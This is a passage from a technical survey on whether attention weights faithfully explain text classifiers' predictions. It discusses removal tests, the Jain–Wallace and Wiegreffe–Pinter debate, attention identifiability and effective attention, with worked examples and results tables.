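Attention agreed best with the annotators, as measured by AUPRC, on five of the seven data sets, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three non-random methods on all seven. On FEVER, a fact-checking data set, its comprehensiveness was 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random scores.

### When the tests contradict each other

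In the same results, gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness in all seven data sets, but attention beat gradients on sufficiency in five of them. Which of the two seems more faithful therefore depends on the test used.

Such reversals don't require noisy data. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a classifier with four inputs, which we can treat as four words, and compare three sets of word scores for one prediction. They add a third criterion, infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs. In this example, infidelity considers the removal of one word at a time. Rescaled so that the full text has a probability of 1, the results for the top two words are:

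| Top two words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Second and third | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Third and fourth | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The first set of scores has an infidelity of zero because each score equals the exact drop in probability when that word alone is removed. It is still the worst of the three on both other tests. The words interact in this classifier, and removing them one at a time doesn't show what happens when two are removed together.

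Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to mean. A darkly highlighted word could mean that the word was necessary for the prediction, that it was sufficient, or that removing it would lower the probability by a certain amount. They argue that the explanation's use should determine which meaning to test. Attention highlights rarely come with a stated meaning, so whoever tests them can choose a test they pass.

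### Texts unlike anything in training

All the removal tests share a more serious flaw with leave-one-out. Part of the change in probability can occur because the altered text is unusual. For example, deleting "charming" leaves "dull but", a fragment that the classifier was probably never trained on. That lack of training matters whether or not the fragment makes sense to a person.

One remedy is to replace a word instead of deleting it, which keeps the other words in their positions. Mylonas and colleagues use BERT's marker for unknown words. In one of their examples, deleting "is" raises the attention weight from "metric" to "amazing" from 0.07 to 0.12, while replacing it with the marker raises the weight only to 0.08. They reject the mask token, the blank that BERT learned to fill in during its general training, because the model would tend to infer a suitable word, making the removed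 word look less important. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses the mask token, following earlier advice. Neither substitute solves the problem, because a review with half its words replaced is still unlike the reviews used to fine-tune the classifier.

A more thorough remedy is to train the classifier on altered texts as well. The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that word scores predict the effects of a set of alterations to within some tolerance, and that the model has been trained on alterations of that kind. This training makes the test more meaningful, but it doesn't help with a classifier already in use, because retraining produces a different model.

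*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how much the scores can depend on unusual inputs. It adds a detector that distinguishes complete texts from altered ones, so that the system can change its output only for the altered ones. On Evidence Inference, a data set of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random word scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 58.2. The highlights were no better, and only the classifier's behaviour on texts that no user would submit had changed.

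The amount of information removed also matters. Some newer tests use the whole range of word scores instead of a fixed cut-off, so a method that spreads its scores widely can remove more of the text than one that concentrates them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes the comparison fairer by correcting for the expected loss of information, but the altered texts are still unusual.

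### Comparing scores between models

A comprehensiveness score also depends on how many words the classifier uses. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models that each take four inputs, all equal to 1. The first adds them with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models output 1, and each model's weights are exactly the right explanation of its output.

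Removing the inputs from most to least important lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model depends mostly on one input.

Real classifiers differ in the same way. On a set of short Yelp reviews, the best possible score for any order of removal was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

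$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}} .$$

Both linear models then score 1. Finding the two limits exactly requires trying every order of removal, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues search only the most promising orders. That search still took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens.

Edin and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on twelve language models. Normalising the scores often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the order of the methods within a model. For comprehensiveness, the rank correlation between the original and normalised scores was 0.81 to 0.99 for methods and 0.25 to 0.93 for models. They also found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that had compared unnormalised scores across models. The earlier comparison between B-cos BERT and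 an ordinary BERT has the same weakness. Counting removals until the decision flips probably does too, since the decision of a model that relies on few words flips after few removals.

Comparing several ways of combining attention on one classifier is therefore safer than comparing classifiers. Mylonas and colleagues did the former on a large scale.

### Optimus: testing hundreds of recipes

Optimus, a system by Mylonas and colleagues, generates an attention highlight for every combination of head, layer and matrix operations in their catalogue, tests them all, and keeps the best. One version chooses a combination for each text. Another chooses one for each predicted label of a text. The version that needs the least computation finds the combination that does best on an initial set of texts from a data set and uses it for all later texts.

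To compare the recipes, Mylonas and colleagues introduce a measure called Ranked Faithful Truthfulness (RFT). It replaces one token at a time and records the change in the predicted probability. For a text of S tokens,

$$\text{RFT} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \frac{v_i}{r_i},$$

where r_i is the token's rank by the absolute size of its importance score. If the score is positive, v_i is the fall in probability when token i disappears. If the score is negative, v_i is the rise. If the score is zero, any change in probability counts against the explanation.

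In "dull but charming", removing "charming" lowers the probability by 0.55, removing "but" lowers it by 0.05, and removing "dull" raises it by 0.25. The [CLS] row ranks the words "charming", "dull", "but", so its RFT is (0.55/1 − 0.25/2 + 0.05/3)/3 = 0.147. The diagonal ranks "dull" first and gets only 0.014. An explanation with the right signs, including a negative score for "dull", would get 0.231, which attention weights can't reach because none of them are negative.

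Mylonas and colleagues tested Optimus with BERT and DistilBERT on seven data sets that cover hate speech, biomedical texts, sentiment and style, and inference between sentences. Five of the data sets have human rationales. The table shows the average rank among ten methods, where 1 is best. The "usual recipe" averages attention over heads, then over layers, and takes the [CLS] row.

| Word scores | BERT, RFT | BERT, AUPRC | DistilBERT, RFT | DistilBERT, AUPRC |
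|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 7.9 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.7 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Usual recipe | 7.7 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| One recipe per data set | 5.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| One recipe per text | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| One recipe per text and label | 1.7 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Usual recipe, scores before softmax | 10.0 | 7.8 | 9.9 | 7.6 |

The usual way of combining attention does about as well as LIME and worse than integrated gradients. The RFT scores can't establish whether choosing a combination for each text is the large improvement it appears to be, because Optimus used RFT to choose the combinations. The usual combination was one of the candidates, so the chosen one could never score lower than it on any text.

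Another problem with choosing recipes this way is that computing RFT already produces leave-one-out scores, because Optimus has to run the classifier once without each token and measure the change in probability. Those scores would get the highest possible RFT, since they have the right signs and put the largest changes first. Optimus therefore does all the computation that leave-one-out requires, then uses the results to find an attention highlight that resembles them. Edin and colleagues mention a related criticism of removal tests, that each test is itself a way of scoring words and may only measure how similar two methods are.

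AUPRC provides an independent comparison, although it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Using one recipe per data set scored better on AUPRC than using one per text, with an average rank of 2.4 against 3.6 on BERT. A likely reason is that searching 784 recipes on a single short text will sometimes find one that matches the removal results by chance, and such matches tend to cancel out over many texts.

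The average ranks also don't show how small some of the differences are. On film reviews, the AUPRC for BERT was 0.176 with the usual recipe, 0.183 with a single recipe for the whole data set and 0.188 with a separate recipe for each text. The gain was larger on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. A single recipe raised the AUPRC there from 0.411 to 0.510. On the HateXplain posts and on biomedical abstracts about cancer, integrated gradients did better than every attention recipe.

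No combination consistently scored best. Among the recipes that did best on individual texts, the mean was the most common way to combine both layers (36 per cent) and heads (27 per cent). The [CLS] row was the most common way to get one score per token (43 per cent), followed by the [CLS] column (24 per cent). Multiplying the heads together was best in only 1 per cent of cases. The usual recipe is thus a reasonable default, though each of its three parts was the best choice less than half the time.

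The pre-softmax scores did badly on RFT because many of the highlights contained only negative scores. The signs of these scores say nothing about the class, but RFT treats every word with a negative score as evidence against the prediction. It also ranks words by absolute value, so when all the scores are negative, the word with the lowest score comes first. On AUPRC, which depends only on the order of the scores, these highlights came much closer to the ordinary attention highlights.

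Mylonas and colleagues justify RFT partly by its correlation with AUPRC, which averaged 0.73 over five data sets for BERT, compared with 0.66 for an older measure that removes only the top word. Methods with a high RFT therefore tend to agree with annotators, but this doesn't show that RFT measures faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on bad reasons should disagree with annotators.

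The different versions also vary enormously in cost. These are the average times for one text with BERT, in seconds:

| Method | HateXplain, by token | Cancer abstracts, by sentence | Film reviews, by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38.3 | 134.9 | 27.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| Fixed attention recipe | 0.00004 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Attention recipe chosen per text | 3.1 | 5.3 | 132.2 |

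The fixed recipe's time excludes the initial search, which happens only once per data set. LIME used 2,000 altered copies of each HateXplain post but only 200 of each longer text, so its times are not comparable between columns. For someone who wants an attention highlight, one recipe per data set is the best compromise in these results. It takes almost no time after the search and has the best average rank for agreement with people, although it is only slightly more faithful than integrated gradients when measured by RFT.

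### ExpNet: learning the combination from human rationales

Optimus chooses from a list of fixed operations. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, instead trains a small neural network, ExpNet, to combine the weights. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 numbers from BERT's last layer: the attention weights from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the twelve heads. A layer of 16 units and a single output unit turn these into an estimated probability that a person would mark the token as important. ExpNet has only 417 learned parameters, and BERT stays unchanged.

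Mihaila used three tasks: sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), grammatical acceptability (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). Mihaila trained ExpNet on rationales from two tasks and tested it on the third. People had marked the rationales in HateXplain, but a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the training rationales for SST-2 and CoLA. Human annotators marked the test texts for all three tasks.

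| Word scores | SST-2, F1 | CoLA, F1 | HateXplain, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet had a higher F1 than all thirteen baselines on every task (the table shows five of the baselines). Averaging the last layer's attention heads beat attention rollout on all three tasks, and rollout did worse than random highlighting on SST-2. ExpNet handled about 14 texts per second, compared with 19 for averaged attention and roughly one every eight seconds for LIME.

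The comparison on CoLA is weaker than it looks because the other explanation methods had to highlight 15 tokens per sentence, often the entire sentence, while ExpNet could highlight only the tokens that scored above 0.5. Averaged attention found every word that the annotators had marked, but it highlighted nearly five times as many words as they did. The random baseline is also doubtful, because Mihaila gives its F1 on CoLA as 0.387 in one table and 0.259 in another. The first figure would put random highlighting ahead of all twelve other baselines. On a ranking measure that needs no cut-off, ExpNet came first only on SST-2.

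A perfect F1 would not make ExpNet faithful, because it is trained to mark the words that people would mark, whether or not the classifier used them. If BERT had learned to treat "Posting" as a sign of atheism, nothing in its training would lead ExpNet to highlight that word, since no annotator had marked anything like it. ExpNet would score higher by highlighting religious vocabulary, and readers would not see the shortcut.

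Half of ExpNet's inputs are attention weights from a word to [CLS] in the last layer, which have no effect on the prediction. Yet the version that Mihaila trained on these weights alone agreed best with people on HateXplain, with an F1 of 0.503 compared with 0.473 for the full network.

Mihaila also trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT had classified correctly. A highlight of sensible words is most likely to mislead when the prediction is wrong, since a person may want to know which irrelevant word caused the mistake. Mihaila argues that plausibility is a better standard than removal tests because those tests are flawed, but accurately describes the results as "explanations aligned with annotator reasoning patterns". The flaws in removal tests are a reason to improve them, but agreement with annotators still isn't evidence about the model.

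### Explanation methods disagree with one another

When there is no known right answer to compare attention with, it can be compared with established methods such as LIME and integrated gradients. This works only if those methods agree with each other. Neely and colleagues measured their agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two methods rank all the words in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. If there are no ties, two methods agree on which of two randomly chosen words is more important with probability (1 + τ)/2.

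On DistilBERT, the methods generally agreed poorly. Neely and colleagues tested two approximate versions of SHAP, one based on integrated gradients and the other on DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a neutral input. On SST-2, these two versions had an average τ of only 0.04, which means they agreed on the order of about 52 per cent of word pairs, hardly better than chance. LIME and integrated gradients agreed more, with a τ of 0.29. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't accept or reject attention because of its correlation with other methods.

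Their results for a BiLSTM are less favourable to attention. On the same sentences, τ was between 0.44 and 0.97 for every pair of methods that did not involve attention, but only between 0.11 and 0.14 for attention and any other method. General disagreement among methods therefore can't explain attention's low agreement with the others in this model. The other methods describe something similar, though they could share a mistake because several of them depend on gradients.

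A low τ can also overstate how much the methods visibly disagree. In one SST-2 sentence, almost all the methods highlighted "technically" and their heatmaps looked fairly alike, but the average τ was 0.01. Most words in a sentence have little effect, so their order can vary almost at random, yet τ gives it as much weight as the order of the important words. Comparing only the top few words reduces this problem but requires another choice of cut-off.

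Some disagreement is unavoidable because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey trace it to choices such as what replaces a missing word and which neutral text serves as the baseline. They also cite a mathematical result that no method of scoring features can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Two methods can therefore give "dull" different scores, each correct for the quantity it computes.

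Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition about the task. This may help find an explanation users can work with, but it selects for plausibility, so it would favour highlighting religious vocabulary over highlighting "Posting".

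## Does changing the attention weights change the prediction?

Removal tests change the text, so the classifier recomputes everything, including its attention weights. Researchers can instead keep the text and word vectors fixed and change only the weights. If an attention highlight shows why a classifier chose a label, moving attention to other words should change the output.

Three papers tested this in 2019 and started a long debate. Their experiments mostly used recurrent classifiers with an attention layer just before the output, so the results don't carry over directly to transformers such as BERT.

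### Does attention agree with gradients?

Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of word importance, gradients and leave-one-out, using Kendall's τ to measure agreement. They trained BiLSTM classifiers and also simpler models in which each word's vector depends on that word alone. The table gives both averages where the two classes of a data set differed.

| Data set | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | No context, gradient |
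|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| SST film-review sentences | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81 |

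Attention and gradients rank a little over two thirds of word pairs in the same order on IMDB, but their agreement on 20 Newsgroups is hardly better than chance. Agreement is much higher when the encoder adds no context, which supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the BiLSTM causes the disagreement by mixing many words into each state.

Some of the agreement in the last column comes from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so in a model without context, a word's gradient contains that word's attention weight as a factor, and a large weight tends to produce a large gradient. Leave-one-out avoids this problem, and its agreement with attention was also higher in models without context than in models with it, by about 0.375 on average.

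Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words can lower τ, but point out that such words should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much. On average, τ between those two measures was more than 0.2 higher than τ between either of them and attention.

### Shuffled and replaced weights

Jain and Wallace kept the BiLSTM's states fixed, shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. This change was small for many texts, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. In the negative film review whose highlight falls on "waste", the predicted probability changed by only 0.006.

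These models compute the class score by multiplying each position's attention weight by its readout (the score for that position alone) and adding the results. If most positions have similar readouts, any set of weights gives nearly the same score. A BiLSTM can easily produce similar readouts, because its state at each position can contain information from the whole review. In their survey of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) describe later work that points to the same cause. In that work, Tutek and Šnajder found that all the input tokens had roughly the same influence on the prediction.

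Shuffling is a blunt test, so Jain and Wallace also searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. For a text with attention weights α and prediction ŷ(α), they looked for alternative weights α̃ that

$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le 0.01 .$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they have no positions in common. The search often found alternatives close to this maximum. For the review with "waste", the search moved the attention to "was", and the probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01.

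Different attention weights that give the same score are easy to find in a small example. In "dull but charming", the positive score was 0.46, with readouts of −3 for "dull", 2 for "charming" and 0 for everything else. Putting 0.23 of the attention on "charming" and 0.77 on the separator also gives 0.46. The new highlight would be darkest on the separator and leave "dull" white.

The Diabetes data set was an exception. The task is to decide whether a hospital discharge summary carries the code for diabetes. For summaries that the model classified as positive, shuffling changed the output a lot, and the search found only weights similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words indicate diabetes very reliably, so the score drops when attention moves away from them. Weights therefore matter more when the evidence is concentrated in a few words.

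### Erasing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention identifies the important inputs to the attention layer itself, a weaker requirement than identifying the important words in the original text. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 again, and ran only the output layer. Most of the models followed the hierarchical design of Yang and colleagues or a flat version of it. In the hierarchical models, the final attention layer weighs sentences, so setting one of its weights to zero removes a whole sentence.

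In these models, the sentence with the most attention usually had a larger effect than a randomly chosen one, and most exceptions were near ties. But the effect was often tiny. Erasing the top sentence changed the predicted label for about 9 per cent of questions in Yahoo Answers, 14 per cent of IMDB reviews, and 10 per cent of Amazon and Yelp reviews. Erasing a random sentence changed the label for about 2 per cent of Yahoo Answers questions. Serrano and Smith found it surprising that the top sentence was unnecessary for the label in most documents, since many have ten or fewer sentences.

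The output layer in these models is linear, so we can calculate what erasing an item does. If item t has weight α_t and readout r_t for a class, and the original class score is f, then rescaling the remaining weights changes the score by

$$f_{-t} - f = \frac{\alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t}\,(f - r_t).$$

Erasing "charming", which has a weight of 0.50 and a readout of 2, changes the score by 1 × (0.46 − 2) = −1.54. But if an item's readout equals the overall score, erasing it changes nothing, even if it had 90 per cent of the attention. This happens when every sentence supports the label equally strongly. Serrano and Smith give the example of a sports question in which any of several sentences could identify the topic on its own.

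To allow for such redundancy, they also erased items one by one until the label changed. They tried four orders: by attention weight, at random, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and by that gradient times the weight. With a linear output layer, this gradient depends on how much an item's readouts favour the predicted class over the others. It does not depend on how much attention the item received.

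Ranking items by gradient still worked better than ranking them by attention. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer items to change the label on more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where it needed fewer items than the attention order outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. The content of the states was therefore a better guide than the attention weights to what the label depended on.

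Whichever order was used, changing the label often took many erasures. For several combinations of model, data set and order, at least half of the texts kept their label until nearly every item was erased. Labels changed sooner with a convolutional encoder, which combines each word only with its neighbours, and much sooner with no encoder. Without an encoder, ordering by attention worked at least as well as ordering by gradients, though ordering by the product of the two often worked better still. This matches Jain and Wallace's result for models without context.

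Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and not a "fail-safe indicator". Their tests covered only the final attention layer and did not include the multi-head attention of transformers.

### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the shuffled and searched-for weights that Jain and Wallace had used. A trained classifier computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights directly and separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the alternatives.

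The second objection is that even if the alternatives were real, finding another set of weights that supports the same prediction wouldn't make the first set wrong. A review classified as positive may contain several good reasons for that label, so attention may provide one of several explanations.

Both objections limit what the search can show. It shows that the output layer would give the same label for a different mixture of states, but not that the attention layer would ever produce that mixture. The second objection does less to defend ordinary highlights, which usually come without a note that other words would have done equally well. A reader who sees "waste" in dark red will probably conclude that the prediction depended on it.

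Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using BiLSTM classifiers on six of the same data sets.

They first trained classifiers that had to give every position the same weight. If these classifiers do as well as ones that learn their attention weights, the task is a poor test of attention. The table gives F1 scores.

| Data set | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
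| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news data sets from their later tests, because a classifier that barely needs attention can't show whether attention explains anything. This weakens some of Jain and Wallace's evidence, including the very low correlations on 20 Newsgroups. Highlights made for such a classifier can also mislead, since they would look equally convincing whether or not the weights contributed to its accuracy.

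Two training runs of the same model can produce different attention weights even if only the random seed differs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different seeds to see how much variation is normal. On SST, the weights stayed fairly similar. For hospital records without the diabetes code, they varied so much that the differences Jain and Wallace had found looked less remarkable.

That result supports the reply's objection that Jain and Wallace's search lacked a baseline. It also weakens the case for attention highlights. If a new seed is enough to change which words in a record are shaded dark, the highlight partly reflects chance in training. It could still describe each model correctly, but it would not identify the words that the task requires.

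**A jointly trained alternative.** Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a complete second model to imitate the first model's predictions while using different attention weights. For each text, the training loss was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where b is the original model and a the alternative. With two classes, TVD is the absolute difference between the predicted probabilities. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as the two sets of weights move apart, and λ determines how much the training rewards this difference. The alternative has to compute its weights with one set of parameters for all texts, so it meets the first objection.

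On IMDB, one such model's attention weights had an average JSD of 0.41 from the original weights, but its predicted probabilities differed by only 0.014 on average and its F1 score was 0.906. On SST, Wiegreffe and Pinter could make the weights almost as different as they liked while hardly changing the predictions. On the other data sets, larger differences in attention eventually changed the predictions, and for a given change in the predictions, the jointly trained models' weights differed less from the originals than those found by Jain and Wallace's search.

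For an IMDB review containing the words "brilliant and moving performances", a search for alternative attention weights on that text alone put all the attention on one arbitrary word. The jointly trained model still spread noticeable weight over several words. Fitting thousands of texts with the same parameters leaves much less freedom than fitting one text at a time.

Developers can even train a classifier to put little attention on words it relies on, as Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020.

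In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the original weights were more useful than the alternatives. They trained a simple network that processes each word without its context, and made it combine the words using weights from another source. The results are again F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
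| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Jointly trained alternative | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked better than those the simple model learned. The alternative weights worked much worse, except on the Anemia dataset, where they were also closer to the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about the relationship between words and labels that alternative weights can't easily reproduce.

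The Diabetes result is less convincing than the IMDB result because its alternative weights came from a model trained with a high λ, whose own F1 score had fallen to 0.690. On IMDB, the alternative model still scored 0.905, while its weights reduced the simple model's score to 0.700.

Even the IMDB result shows only that the original weights pick out words that are informative without their context, not that the original highlight is faithful. The alternative BiLSTM may have moved the same information into states at other positions and then attended to those states. Its weights would then be useless to a model without context, but they would correctly describe where the BiLSTM found the information. The test can't distinguish informative words from words that a particular model relied on, although they are often the same.

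Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, estimated how much information the states at each attention rank contained about the model's output. In a BiLSTM with additive attention, which scores each state with a small network, higher-ranked states tended to be more informative, even after the model had been trained to move its attention, as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's work. The attention and the information seemed to move together. The results were less favourable for scaled dot-product attention, the type used in transformers. They are also averages over a data set, so they can't validate the highlight of a single text.

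### What each side conceded

The two papers disagree less sharply than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out are not a ground truth, and that attention might agree with these measures on the few most important words. They also acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, in which case they thought a model should highlight all of them.

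Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing. They confirmed that alternative weights exist for some classification tasks, even when a whole model has to produce them, and said this should make anyone who wants attention to provide the one true explanation cautious. They also accepted that if an explanation has to show how the inputs led to the output, it matters that very different weights can give the same prediction.

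The remaining dispute was mostly about the meaning of "explanation". Attention can often provide an explanation in the sense of a plausible reason for the label. But if an explanation must identify the words that the prediction depended on, none of the experiments shows that attention does this reliably, and Serrano and Smith's erasures show many cases where it does not.

### Why different weights can give the same output

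Suppose three tokens have one-number value vectors of 0, 1 and 2. Attention weights of (0, 1, 0) give a weighted sum of 1, and so do weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5). One highlight would show only the middle token and the other would show everything except the middle token, but the rest of the network receives the same number. (Softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0, but 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 also both give 1.)

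Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this happens whenever a text is long enough. To change the weights without changing a head's output, we need a set of adjustments ã_t that satisfies

$$\sum_t \tilde{a}_t v_t = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_t \tilde{a}_t = 0 .$$

The first condition keeps the weighted sum of the value vectors the same, and the second keeps the total weight at 1. If each value vector has d_v entries, the two conditions give d_v + 1 linear equations with one unknown per token. With more than d_v + 1 tokens, these equations always have a nonzero solution. Softmax weights are all positive, so we can make the adjustments small enough to keep every weight positive. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give exactly the same output. In the example, the adjustments are multiples of (1, −2, 1).

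Each head in the smaller BERT has value vectors with 64 entries, so a text needs at least 66 tokens to guarantee that some change in the attention weights leaves the head's output the same. At BERT's maximum length of 512 tokens, each row of weights can vary in at least 447 independent directions without affecting that output.

The attention weights have even more freedom in Jain and Wallace's classifiers. Only one number, the class score, has to stay the same, so there are two equations instead of 65. An average IMDB review in their data has 179 tokens, which leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can change. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point informally. This freedom explains why the search succeeded so often, and why its success is little evidence about the particular classifier.

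Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that Brunner and colleagues ignored how a head produces its weights. The scores come from queries and keys with a limited number of entries, so a head can't produce every possible attention matrix. Some of the alternative matrices may therefore be impossible, although they agree that the weights are still not always unique. The limit restricts the matrix as a whole but not a single row considered on its own, and in BERT's last layer only the [CLS] row affects the label.

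As a remedy, they suggest giving each head longer value vectors and adding the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. This made the weights more identifiable without reducing performance on ten text classification data sets. But even if no other weights could produce the same head output, the weights would not necessarily be faithful, because a token that contributes nothing could still have a large weight.

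### Removing the part of the weights that has no effect

Brunner and colleagues propose dividing the weights into a part that cancels out and a part that determines the output, which they call effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, explain how to compute it. A singular value decomposition of the value vectors finds the directions u_j in which the weights can change without affecting the weighted sum. Subtracting those directions from a row of weights a gives

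$$a^{\perp} = a - \sum_j \langle a, u_j \rangle\, u_j ,$$

where ⟨a, u_j⟩ is the dot product. In the three-token example, both (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) become (0, 0.2, 0.4), which again gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. The new weights don't sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative.

Sun and Marasović applied this to BERT on five tasks. Effective attention generally gave less weight than ordinary attention to the separator and punctuation, and more to nouns, verbs and pronouns. Brunner and colleagues had suggested from one example that effective attention would also disregard [CLS], but Sun and Marasović found no such effect.

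Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that attention does determine the output once the part of the weights that has no effect on it is removed. Their version, efficient attention, removes that part and keeps the sum of the weights at 1. They applied it to ordinary attention weights and to alternative weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments that gave the same predictions. Both sets reduced to the same efficient attention, within numerical precision. Replacing one efficient attention with another changed the predictions.

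This answers the objection that many different weights can produce the same output, but only almost by definition. The method gives two sets of weights the same efficient attention exactly when they produce the same head output. In the three-token example, both sets become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A highlight based on these weights would colour all three tokens alike, including the first, whose value vector is 0.

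Naim and Asher also offer a proof that these weights can never be negative, but a small example contradicts this claim. With values of 0, 1 and 10 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the third efficient weight is about −0.04. Naim and Asher consider multiple explanations fairly harmless in text classification, since a film review may be favourable because of any one of several passages.

### Different attention in equally good models

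One objection to changing a finished model's attention weights is that the model would never have produced the new ones. A more demanding test is to train complete transformers on the same task and compare their attention. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets. For example, "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. The models had to predict the next bracket.

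An obvious way for a model to choose the right closing bracket is to attend to the most recent bracket that is still open, which would be visible in the attention weights. Most of the trained models did not show this pattern, although all of them predicted the closing bracket correctly at least 97 per cent of the time.

The researchers trained two-layer models from 40 random starting points and compared their attention matrices on one sequence of 16 brackets. For each pair of matrices, they added up the squared differences between the entries. The average was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for random attention matrices. The models did the same task almost equally well, but their attention patterns differed from each other nearly as much as random ones do.

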